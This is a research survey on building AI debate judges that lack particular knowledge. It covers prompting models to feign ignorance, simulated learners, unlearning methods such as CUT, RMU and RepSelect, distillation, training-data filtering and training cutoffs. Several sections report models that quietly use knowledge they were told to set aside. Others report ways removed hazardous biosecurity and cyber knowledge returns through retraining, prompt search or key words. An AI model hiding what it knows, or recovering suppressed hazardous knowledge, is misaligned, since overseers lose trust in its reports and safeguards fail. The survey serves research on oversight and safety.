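A model pretending not to know something can fail in two opposite ways. It can use knowledge it is supposed to lack, as the models in the forecasting study did, or it can exaggerate its ignorance, making mistakes that an uninformed person wouldn't make or refusing to learn from the arguments. The history professor doesn't know Python, but she knows that 14 is not less than 5, and she can apply a rule if a debater explains it clearly.

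Models asked to play ordinary people have been too accurate in one experiment and not accurate enough in another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a test of GPT-4o judges with personas that copied the human participants' demographic details and views on COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the personas and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, so the personas made the model's accuracy less like that of people. When Carro and colleagues used prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards, as if the role required it not to be persuaded.

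An instruction that reduces one failure can make the other worse. "Use nothing but the transcript" might stop a judge from using its knowledge of Python, but it might also stop it from using the arithmetic and common sense that a real person would bring. When Zhang's models filtered scenes for themselves, net use of secrets fell on private messages, but use of permitted messages fell too, by 41 points.

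### Keeping a record of what the person knows

An experimenter can keep a separate list of what the simulated person knows, rather than let the model decide. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *KNOWSIM* to simulate people learning from a chatbot. They divided each topic into concepts and recorded which ones a learner had to understand before others. For each concept, the simulated user was unaware, struggling, partly informed or well informed. A language model wrote the user's messages and was told not to mention concepts the user was unaware of.

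Fixed rules determined what the simulated user learned. A good explanation raised the user's understanding of a concept by one level, while a passing mention could only raise it from unaware to struggling. The user couldn't master a concept before its prerequisites, learned less when a message contained too much new material, and forgot nothing during a conversation. These rules address the refusal to learn because whether an explanation has worked doesn't depend on the judgment of the model playing the user.

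Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 conversations between people and chatbots. They tested whether simulated and real users favoured the same chatbot or teaching style, counting only cases where people showed a reasonably clear difference. The two agreed in 27 of 37 comparisons on mathematics and 26 of 35 on questions from professional fields. Agreement was highest for novices, at 13 of 13 in mathematics and 10 of 12 in professional fields, but no better than chance for people with intermediate knowledge of mathematics. On ratings of conversation quality, the simulator agreed with people 77% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for simpler prompts.

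These results are encouraging for ranking chatbots as tutors, and they are relevant to debate because a debate judge should resemble a novice. But the tutors were trying to help, while one of the debaters is usually defending a wrong answer. The simulator cannot represent a user who has learned a concept wrongly. Suppose a debater gives a clear but false account of a Python rule. The model that rates explanations might accept it, and the simulated user would then move closer to knowing the true rule. Or the model might spot the error, in which case its own knowledge would protect the simulated user from being misled. To use this method for debate, an experimenter would need to add false beliefs and rules for how the user acquires them.

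Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that the assistant models used in most simulations are the wrong choice. A language model first learns to continue text by many different people. Further training then turns it into an assistant with one consistent voice, which makes it less able to speak as anyone else. The researchers compared seven models before and after this further training on five collections of conversations. Before it, the models predicted real people's messages about as well as their own, but afterwards they predicted their own much better than people's.

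The earlier versions sometimes go off topic, so Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model. The untuned model writes several replies, and an assistant model picks one without editing it. In their experiments, tandem models gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety.

The tests checked whether the messages resembled those of people, not whether the model lacked any knowledge. The untuned model has most of the same facts in its weights, though it may be more likely to continue the words of someone who is plainly mistaken. In a tandem judge, the assistant could also leak its knowledge into the verdict. If the untuned model wrote eight verdicts, five for the wrong answer and three for the right one, an assistant that knew the answer could select one of the three. An experimenter could avoid this by letting the assistant reject only off-topic verdicts, then drawing one of the rest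 at random.

### Why the right average is not enough

A feigning judge can score the same as people without getting the same questions wrong. This limits a natural way to validate one, which is to adjust its instructions until the scores match. Balog and Bakken tested an extreme version of this method by randomly turning a model's correct answers into wrong ones until its average matched that of the pupils. There was almost no relation between the questions that the model and the pupils got wrong.

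Debate judges can also have the same average accuracy but disagree on individual debates. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o without a persona was almost exactly as accurate as people, but it agreed with the human judge on only 67.9% of the debates. Two judges who were each right about 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o's agreement with people was only modestly higher than that.

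Matching averages can be even more misleading when an experimenter measures gap recovered. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, so that it is really right 90% of the time. Told to act ignorant, it guesses on every question and scores 50% unaided. It then reads a set of debates that contain no useful evidence. The debates give it an excuse to be persuaded, so it picks the answer it knew all along in many of them and scores 80%. With an informed baseline of 90%,

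gap recovered = (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75

A strong model that pretends not to know the answers might score 50% before a good debate and 80% after it, the same as a person with no knowledge, even though it learned nothing from the debates. A wide gap between baselines normally shows that a judge needs help, but here the model would have produced the gap by pretending.

### A twin test for debate judges

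Zhang's measure could be adapted to detect this, though Zhang did not test the version proposed here. For knowledge in the prompt, the experimenter would give the judge a note containing the answer, tell it to ignore the note, and have it judge a debate. The experimenter would then repeat the debate with a note giving the other answer. Any systematic difference in the verdicts would be leakage.

For knowledge in the weights, the experimenter could train two copies of the judge on invented documents that differ in one fact. In one set, a town closed its bridge because of a flood, and in the other because of a fire. Both copies would receive instructions to judge as someone who had never read the documents, and both would read the same debates about why the bridge closed. Then

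leakage = share of "flood" verdicts from the flood copy − share from the fire copy

If the flood copy chose "flood" in 70 of 100 debates and the fire copy chose it in 30, leakage would be 40 percentage points. Guessing would cancel out, and so would anything in the debates that made one side more convincing, because both copies would read the same transcripts.

A judge that ignored everything would score well on this test, so a second measure is needed to detect a judge that exaggerates ignorance in this way. This measure would keep the judge's knowledge the same and change the transcript. A debater would quote good evidence for a flood in half of the debates and equally good evidence for a fire in the other half. Uptake would be the share of "flood" verdicts in debates with the flood evidence minus the share in debates with the fire evidence. Real non-experts could judge the same debates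 to show how much uptake to expect.

| Hypothetical judge | Leakage | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 0 | 50 |
| Convincing imitation | 2 | 48 |
| Knows too much | 40 | 45 |
| Caricature | 1 | 10 |

The experimenter should repeat the test with several prompt layouts, because layout mattered so much in Zhang's experiments. But repetition won't show whether one recently trained fact is easier or harder to suppress than something the model saw thousands of times in training, such as the rules of Python. Low leakage on invented facts would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

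### No direct test against people

No published debate experiment appears to have compared a model pretending not to know something with people who really didn't know it. The two closest experiments gave models beliefs or personas to match people's, which is a different task from leaving out what people don't know. Simulated learners have a longer history, but they too have often not been validated. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies had no formal validation.

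Until someone runs such a comparison, results from a judge model feigning ignorance apply only to that model and prompt, and are not good evidence of how accurate uninformed people would be. They may not even rank protocols reliably. A judge that still uses the correct answer while feigning ignorance can reject a dishonest consultant without any help from an opponent, which would make consultancy look safer than it is and hide part of debate's advantage. A judge that exaggerates ignorance by ignoring the arguments would also hide that advantage, because debate could not improve its accuracy.

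Li and colleagues recommend testing forecasts only on events that happened after every model's training data ended. Debate experimenters can do the same, or use a text that was not in the judge's training data. If they have to use questions the judge might be able to answer from its training, they should first measure its accuracy without telling it to act like a non-expert. A model that scores 85% on that test should not count as a non-expert, even if it scores 50% when told to act like one.

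## Can the knowledge be removed from a trained judge?

Unlearning, or further training to remove knowledge from a finished model, could in principle produce a judge that reasons well but doesn't know the subject. A model that had really forgotten Python, for example, would not have to pretend to be a non-expert. Most work on unlearning has other aims, such as deleting private data or keeping a model from helping someone build a weapon. Unlearning is harder for a debate judge in one respect, because the judge has to read a long argument about the subject it is supposed to have forgotten.

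### Training a model to forget

An experimenter starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. A simple method called gradient difference then trains the model to minimise

loss = (error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)

where error measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training therefore makes the model worse at the forget set while keeping it good at the retain set.

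*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes how a language model can write the forget set in the form of textbooks, so that nobody has to collect it by hand. For removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, the textbooks worked better than excerpts from the novels. An experimenter who wanted a judge ignorant of Python could have a model write a Python textbook as the forget set.

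Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called CUT, along with 4,157 four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. CUT starts with pairs of prompts, such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and the same sentence with "an expert" instead of "a novice". It subtracts the activations for the expert prompt from those for the novice prompt to get a direction, *h*, that points from expertise towards ignorance.

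They then trained a copy of the model. For a passage *x*, let old(*x*) be the original model's activations at one layer and new(*x*) the copy's. Training minimised

forget loss = ‖new(*x*) − (old(*x*) + *c* × *h*)‖², for passages in the forget set

retain loss = ‖new(*x*) − old(*x*)‖², for passages in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

*c* sets how far to push the activations towards ignorance, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. The forget set contained biology papers and documents from a code-sharing site, and the retain set contained Wikipedia text. Like feigned ignorance, CUT starts from an instruction to act like a novice, but it builds the effect into the weights.

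| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. On just two questions, they ran an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer. The search needed fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

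Later studies mostly test CUT's successor, RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction instead of towards those of a novice. Some other methods do not change the weights, and instead edit activations or filter text while the model runs. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that such methods may stop a model from expressing knowledge it still has.

### Removed or only hidden?

Training can also hide knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and nobody could work out from general knowledge that it wasn't 1949. If unlearning removes this fact, the model's final weights should not depend, except by chance, on whether the true year was 1948 or 1949.

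To test for hidden knowledge, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Learning one fact in the set didn't help with the rest, so if accuracy on the 157 went back up, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

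For knowledge from the model's original training, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. Lucky guesses keep the rate above zero even when a fact is completely gone, but they can't account for 88%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

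Invented birthdays that the researchers added to the model by further training were easier to remove. Recovery was below 35% for two of the methods but still high for RMU. An experimenter who tests unlearning on invented facts could therefore be too quick to conclude that it would also work on knowledge of Python.

Newer unlearning methods do better. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) split a model's activations on the forget set into components and ranked them from largest to smallest by how much they varied. For biological hazards, the largest components represented general words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and even "the", while the smallest represented details such as the name of a virus strain. In older unlearning methods, 33% to 41% of the analysed change was in the 50 largest components, and in retraining the figure was 34%. Retraining therefore reverses the older methods easily,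 and those methods also damage the model's handling of ordinary language.

RepSelect weakens the largest components before it changes the weights, so only about 6% of the change falls on those components. After unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B gave correct answers about biological hazards a probability of 1.7%, and retraining on related facts raised this to at most 3.3%. Accuracy on general exam questions stayed within one or two percent of the original. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that retraining easily reverses changes to the dominant components but not most changes to minor ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that resistance to retraining depends on which weights change, not how far they move. The 88% figure therefore probably reflects the methods of 2024 more than a limit on what unlearning can do.

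### Copying the behaviour without the knowledge

Another approach is distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with a small model that had learned English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one that had seen only English. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. When they instead trained a network from random weights to produce the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

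The two imitators behaved almost identically, but only one had hidden knowledge of Korean in its weights. Similarly, an experimenter can't tell from a judge's low unaided accuracy whether the judge has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

Lee and colleagues then applied ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the results into fresh networks. These relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the forgotten material. A cheaper version partly scrambles the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

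starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α makes the forgetting more lasting, but the repair then takes more computing power. At its strongest, the method matched retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. A mild version tested on Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy on general exam questions by 4.88% on average, which the paper attributes to too little distillation.

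Most experimenters can't afford even 60% of the cost of training a large judge from scratch. RepSelect is the more realistic option because a run takes 5 to 20 minutes on models of up to 16 billion parameters.

### What a transcript could bring back

A judge's weights don't change during a debate, so the recovery rates that Deeb and Roger measured after retraining don't estimate how much knowledge a transcript would bring back. However, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising certain key words in the prompt can bring forgotten knowledge back without retraining. It argues that unlearning works by shifting the model's attention away from those words. Debaters arguing about a Python function would use the subject's key words in every speech, and could unintentionally restore the judge's knowledge.

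The RepSelect experiments include a test closer to judging, in which the model read five solved questions on related facts before answering a new one. On biological hazards, the original Llama model scored 0.517. Models unlearned with two older methods scored 0.510 and 0.511, the model unlearned with RMU scored 0.294, and the one unlearned with RepSelect scored 0.001. The high scores don't necessarily mean that the five examples restored any knowledge, because the researchers set a tight limit on side effects, and some older methods had removed very little under that limit.

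RepSelect's score is a good result for keeping dangerous knowledge from an attacker, but a non-expert would score higher, since guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A model that is almost never right must be avoiding the correct answer or failing to give a usable one. Unusable answers are probably part of the reason, since even the original version of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 0.163.

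No published debate experiment appears to have used an unlearned judge. The closest work is on simulated pupils. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made Mistral-7B unlearn up to 903 questions about Python to create a beginner for human students to teach. Its accuracy on other questions about the same concepts fell from about 85% to below 50%. A second model then coached it through its mistakes, and it regained part of what it had lost.

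One question was about a Python command that raises a new error "from" an earlier one. Before coaching, the pupil answered that the command hides the earlier error from attackers. After coaching, it correctly answered that the command links the two errors so that a programmer can trace the cause.

This is how a debate judge should respond to a good argument. But Song and colleagues retrained the pupil on the coaching dialogue before it tried again, so they didn't test whether it could learn just by reading the dialogue. Their method also trained the model towards plausible wrong answers. The confident explanation about attackers looks more like a misconception than ignorance, and a judge with misconceptions may start a debate on the wrong side.

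### The reminder check

Before running any debates, an experimenter can test whether a transcript would revive a judge's knowledge. The basic check is to measure the judge's unaided accuracy, show the judge related text that doesn't contain the answer, and measure its accuracy again. The best text is a transcript of a debate about a different question in the same subject, because it resembles what the judge will read later.

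Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Giving the judge an equally long transcript about gardening shows whether accuracy changes just because the prompt is longer. Testing a judge who never knew Python, such as a person who can't program, shows how much the related text teaches by itself. Deeb and Roger used a similar control when they retrained a model on some invented birthdays it had never seen, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest.

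The figures below are invented, for two-option questions about Python.

| Text shown before the question | Unlearned judge | Judge who never knew Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 51% |
| Gardening debate | 51% | 51% |
| Python debate without the answer | 71% | 55% |
| Python debate with good evidence for the answer | 80% | 78% |

The unlearned judge scored 20 points higher with the related debate than with the gardening debate. The other judge scored four points higher, which is the gain from reading the text itself. The remaining 16 points came from knowledge still in the unlearned judge's weights. Without the third row, the unlearned judge would look like an ideal non-expert who starts at 52% and learns from a good debate. With 200 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so detecting a small revival of the removed knowledge would take many more questions.

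The experimenter can also run this check during a debate by giving a copy of the judge the transcript so far after each round and asking it about something in Python that neither debater has mentioned. If accuracy on these questions rises from round to round, the judge is gradually ceasing to be a non-expert. The questions must go to a copy so that they don't become part of what the judge reads.

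Unaided accuracy far below 50% is also a failure. A judge that picks the right answer to only 10% of two-option questions must have information about the answers, since reversing its choices would give the right answer 90% of the time. Methods that train a model on wrong answers could produce such a judge.

### A judge that cannot be taught

*UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that a model can use forgotten knowledge once someone puts it back in the prompt, even if unlearning removed it completely. That is a weakness if the aim is to keep the model from using forbidden information, but a debate judge needs this ability to learn the forgotten subject from the debaters.

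Many unlearned models can't use the removed knowledge even when the prompt supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) taught two models about fictional authors, made them unlearn some of the authors, and then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, models unlearned with RMU scored 0.00 and 0.05. In one case, the prompt included an author's full name, but when asked for that name, the model replied with a string of unrelated words. A judge like this would pass the reminder check but couldn't use the information presented in a debate.

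Gradient difference also brought the smaller model's score down to nearly zero. Two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did less damage, with scores between 0.81 and 0.97. To reduce the damage, Peng and colleagues added a third term to the training objective that penalises the model for answering differently from the original when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. This raised the RMU scores to 0.99 and 0.97, while the score for answering from memory rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

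This result is promising for debate, but in the main test the prompt stated the answer almost word for word and nothing in it contradicted that answer. Scores fell when the researchers mixed in conflicting statements, though the modified models still did better than the unmodified ones. Debates always contain conflicting statements, so experimenters should test a judge with both true and false evidence.

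### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

A history professor judging a debate about Python still understands "list", "count" and "less than", but unlearning might remove some of that basic understanding from a trained judge. After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B kept most of its accuracy in college biology and computer science but lost much of it in introductory virology and computer security. These losses barely showed in its overall score on general exam questions, which fell by only 1.5 points.

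This damage is greatest in subjects close to the forgotten one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples are damaged more the closer they are to the forget set in the model's internal representation. One cause is that models store related subjects together. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, using a technique that separated biology from other subjects to varying degrees, then made each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, damage to other subjects was about a quarter as large in the models with the clearest separation as in the least separated one, under two of three unlearning methods. The difference was smaller and less certain under the third. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the retain set didn't cover, were damaged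 more than distant subjects.

Adding neighbouring subjects to the retain set is meant to preserve the judge's knowledge of them, but it can make the forgetting less effective. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on general biology and computing, but found that CUT worked better with unrelated text, which didn't reteach what they were trying to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget* takes the opposite approach and trains more heavily on the nearest retained examples. For a judge of Python debates, a compromise might be a retain set of arithmetic, logic puzzles and debates about other technical subjects.

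*PreUnlearn* (2026) measures damage separately for the forgotten material, closely related passages and distant subjects. An unlearned judge also needs a test of whether it can still follow an argument about the forgotten subject. If that subject is Python, the experimenter can give the original and unlearned models the same short functions, with every necessary rule written out, and ask what each function returns. If the original model gets 90% right and the unlearned one 60%, unlearning has damaged the judge's reasoning or vocabulary as well as its knowledge of Python. Its mistakes in a debate would then be poor evidence of how a history professor who doesn't know Python would judge.

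## Can a judge be trained without the knowledge in the first place?

An unlearned judge may still have the forgotten subject somewhere in its weights, whereas a model that never read about the subject has nothing to recover. An experimenter can get such a model by filtering the subject out of the training text and training a new model. The experimenter can also use a time cutoff, by taking a model whose training text ends on a known date and asking it about something that happened later.

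### Filtering out a subject

The fullest test of leaving knowledge out of training comes from research on misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training text could keep a freely downloadable model from learning things that would help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what the researchers had left out of the training text.

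To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list the technical terms in 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subject, then discard terms that weren't specific to it, which left 6,178. A program flagged every document in the training text that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless. This cut the share removed in the final stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

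O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a separate test, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without ever showing it the options together.

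| Training text | Biosecurity, options visible | Biosecurity, options not shown together | General exam questions (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly changed. When the models couldn't compare the options, both filters brought them close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the options visible, the weakly filtered model was still nine points above chance, half the unfiltered model's margin. A debate judge always sees the competing answers, so the result with visible options better indicates how ignorant the judge would be. On the 405 easily guessed questions, the same model scored 57%. Experimenters who exclude a subject from training therefore still need to write wrong answers that are as plausible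 as the right ones.

The filtered models do seem to score lower because they lack knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice practice, in case the filter had removed too many examples of the format, but the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one. Many unlearned models recover quickly with further training, but the filtered models were still behind after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. Adding false information worked less well than leaving out true information. When the researchers mixed in papers that Claude had rewritten to be wrong, the models' scores on the subject often went up, perhaps because the papers familiarized them with the subject's concepts.

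### A weak safeguard that suits a judge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when someone supplies the missing information. Claude wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Experts were meant to know the answers already, while non-experts were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from one of the organisations behind the experiment, suggests that the small remaining difference may come from the unfiltered model combining the abstract with what it already knew.

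A model's ability to learn from its prompt is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because anyone with the right paper can paste it in. But experimenters want this ability in a debate judge, because the judge starts out ignorant and can still learn from what the debaters quote.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of the unwanted subject. Those models did badly on the questions even when the abstract contained the answer. Like the judges Peng and colleagues made with RMU, they would score 50% before a two-sided debate and not much more after it, however good the arguments were.

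The test was much easier than judging a debate, though. EleutherAI compares it to a search tool that always finds the right page, with no misleading or conflicting information. A debate judge reads two accounts, one of which is wrong. So the experiment shows that a filtered model can read about the missing subject, but not that it can weigh arguments about it.

Someone could check this fairly easily, because O'Brien and colleagues have released the models. They would first have to train the models to follow instructions, which O'Brien and colleagues had not done. This probably wouldn't bring the knowledge back, since further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore it in the filtered models, although the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. Debates about other subjects could likewise be used as training material.

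### What filtering costs

One training run took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas Sondej and colleagues' unlearning method takes minutes. The contract for all the runs came to $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. A researcher who wants judges ignorant of five subjects would need five models, or one ignorant of all five.

The filter also removed a lot of unrelated text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about it. Filtering by token instead of by document is more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this removed more medical knowledge for the same damage to everything else, and that both kinds of filtering worked better as training runs got larger. The improvement with scale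 is encouraging because a useful judge would need more than 6.9 billion parameters. But the token-filtered models' answers to medical questions were four times less coherent and relevant, as well as ten times less correct, whereas a person who knows no medicine can still talk coherently about it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. By that standard, an obscure laboratory technique would be a better subject to exclude than Python. People write about Python all over the web, and a model that had read only about JavaScript could work out much of it anyway. To get a judge as ignorant of Python as the history professor, an experimenter would probably have to remove every programming language, and nobody has measured what that would do to the judge's reasoning.

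The larger problem is that the resulting judge is weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the full set of biosecurity questions right. It scored 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 72%. A company already planning a large training run could filter out a subject at very little extra cost and get a capable judge, but its product would also lack that subject unless the company paid for a second run.

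### Asking about what happened later

A training cutoff can provide a strong judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, with almost no extra work. Suppose a judge's training ended in August 2025 and a court overturned a planning decision in October 2026. The debaters receive the ruling and argue about why the court overturned the decision, while the judge sees only the debate. Giving the same judge the ruling would provide the informed baseline.

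This is a hidden-text design in which the judge can't have read the text before. The debaters can be copies of the judge, because their advantage comes from the documents. This design would also have helped Carro and colleagues, who chose obscure developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two of their model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered correctly about 85% of the time before any debate. If the developments had been announced after these two models' training ended, their initial accuracy should have been much closer to 50%.

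*Re-Search* (2026) lists knowledge cutoffs of June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, so by December 2026 experimenters should have more than a year of events that are new to all three. Stated cutoffs are approximate. DeepSeek's documentation gives about May 2025 as the end of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's data, while an audit of the model's behaviour estimated July. Experimenters should therefore leave a margin of a few months or test the judge themselves. They can test it with *LLMLagBench* (2025), which has 1,713 questions about news from the previous five years. The real end of a model's knowledge is the point at which its accuracy drops.

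The harder part is finding events that the judge can't predict. The model that drafted questions for *LLMLagBench* sometimes asked about regularly scheduled events, so the researchers checked all 8,400 candidates by hand and rejected most of them. Some of the questions they kept are still partly guessable. In a debate with two options, a judge who knows how courts usually rule could score well above 50% on the planning case without any evidence. The experimenter could detect this from the unaided baseline and drop the questions that the judge tends to get right.

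Changes in the law are another source of questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a method that takes a provision of German law that changed after a model's cutoff, uses a language model to confirm that the change is substantive, such as a new deadline or amount, and then creates a case that depends on the new version. In a debate, it would be better if neither debater defended the old rule, because a judge who had learned it would start out favoring the wrong answer. If the deadline had changed from 30 days to 45, for example, the debaters could argue for 45 and 60.

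A recent training cutoff leaves only a narrow gap in a judge's knowledge. The judge in the planning case doesn't know about one ruling but still knows planning law, so it resembles a lawyer who missed the ruling more than someone who never studied law. As in other hidden-text experiments, debate might help mainly by showing the judge the right passage. Next year's models may also have been trained on text about the ruling, and perhaps on the published debates, in which case other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment with a newer judge.

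### Models built for successive dates

More events fall after an older judge model's training data ends, but older models also tend to be less capable. Economists have a similar problem when they ask a model to predict 2015 share prices from that year's news, because its training data may include what happened. Some have therefore trained series of models with successive cutoff dates, each only on text from before its cutoff.

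The early models trained only on text from before a cutoff date were small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and reports that the cutoffs did not reduce performance. That result comes from tests of language understanding and of predicting share returns from news, which are less demanding than judging a debate. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions, which could at least be given a transcript and a question, but reports that they perform worse than current models.

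The largest date-restricted models are those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of dated web text. They approach Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which had no date restriction, in common sense and language comprehension. This is progress, but Gemma-3-4B is small and LLaMA-7B dates from 2023. Each cutoff also requires heavy curation and another round of training (*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, 2025). There is little reason to train such a model for a debate experiment when a far stronger one with a cutoff last year is free.

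### Judges from 1913 and 1930

Historical language models are trained on no text from about the last hundred years, so they might be ignorant of whole subjects, which a recent training cutoff can't achieve.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on a collection of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. Other examples include GPT-1900 and Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

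A model trained only on text from before 1931 has read nothing about digital computers, so Python is new to it. Levine and colleagues showed such models a few Python functions and asked them to write others. The models sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that reverses the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A history professor could do the same after a short explanation. This is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar subject from the prompt, as a judge has to.

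But the professor lacks only knowledge of Python, while talkie also lacks knowledge of television, antibiotics and everything else since 1930. Debaters would have to explain far more to talkie than to the professor, and any of these gaps might cause its mistakes.

The other difficulty is reasoning. Luo and colleagues compared historical and modern models, before any instruction training, on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag). They also rewrote some of the scenes in 1800s prose.

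| Model | Parameters | Text up to | School science | Everyday scenes | Scenes in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

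Part of the gap comes from style, since talkie nearly catches up with Qwen3-4B when the scenes are in old prose. Similarly, when Levine and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text with the same amount of computation, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the modern model's lead. Much of the rest may come from poor scans. Training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Still, even with more than three times as many parameters, talkie comes close to Qwen3-4B only when the scenes are in old prose.

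### Text from the wrong century

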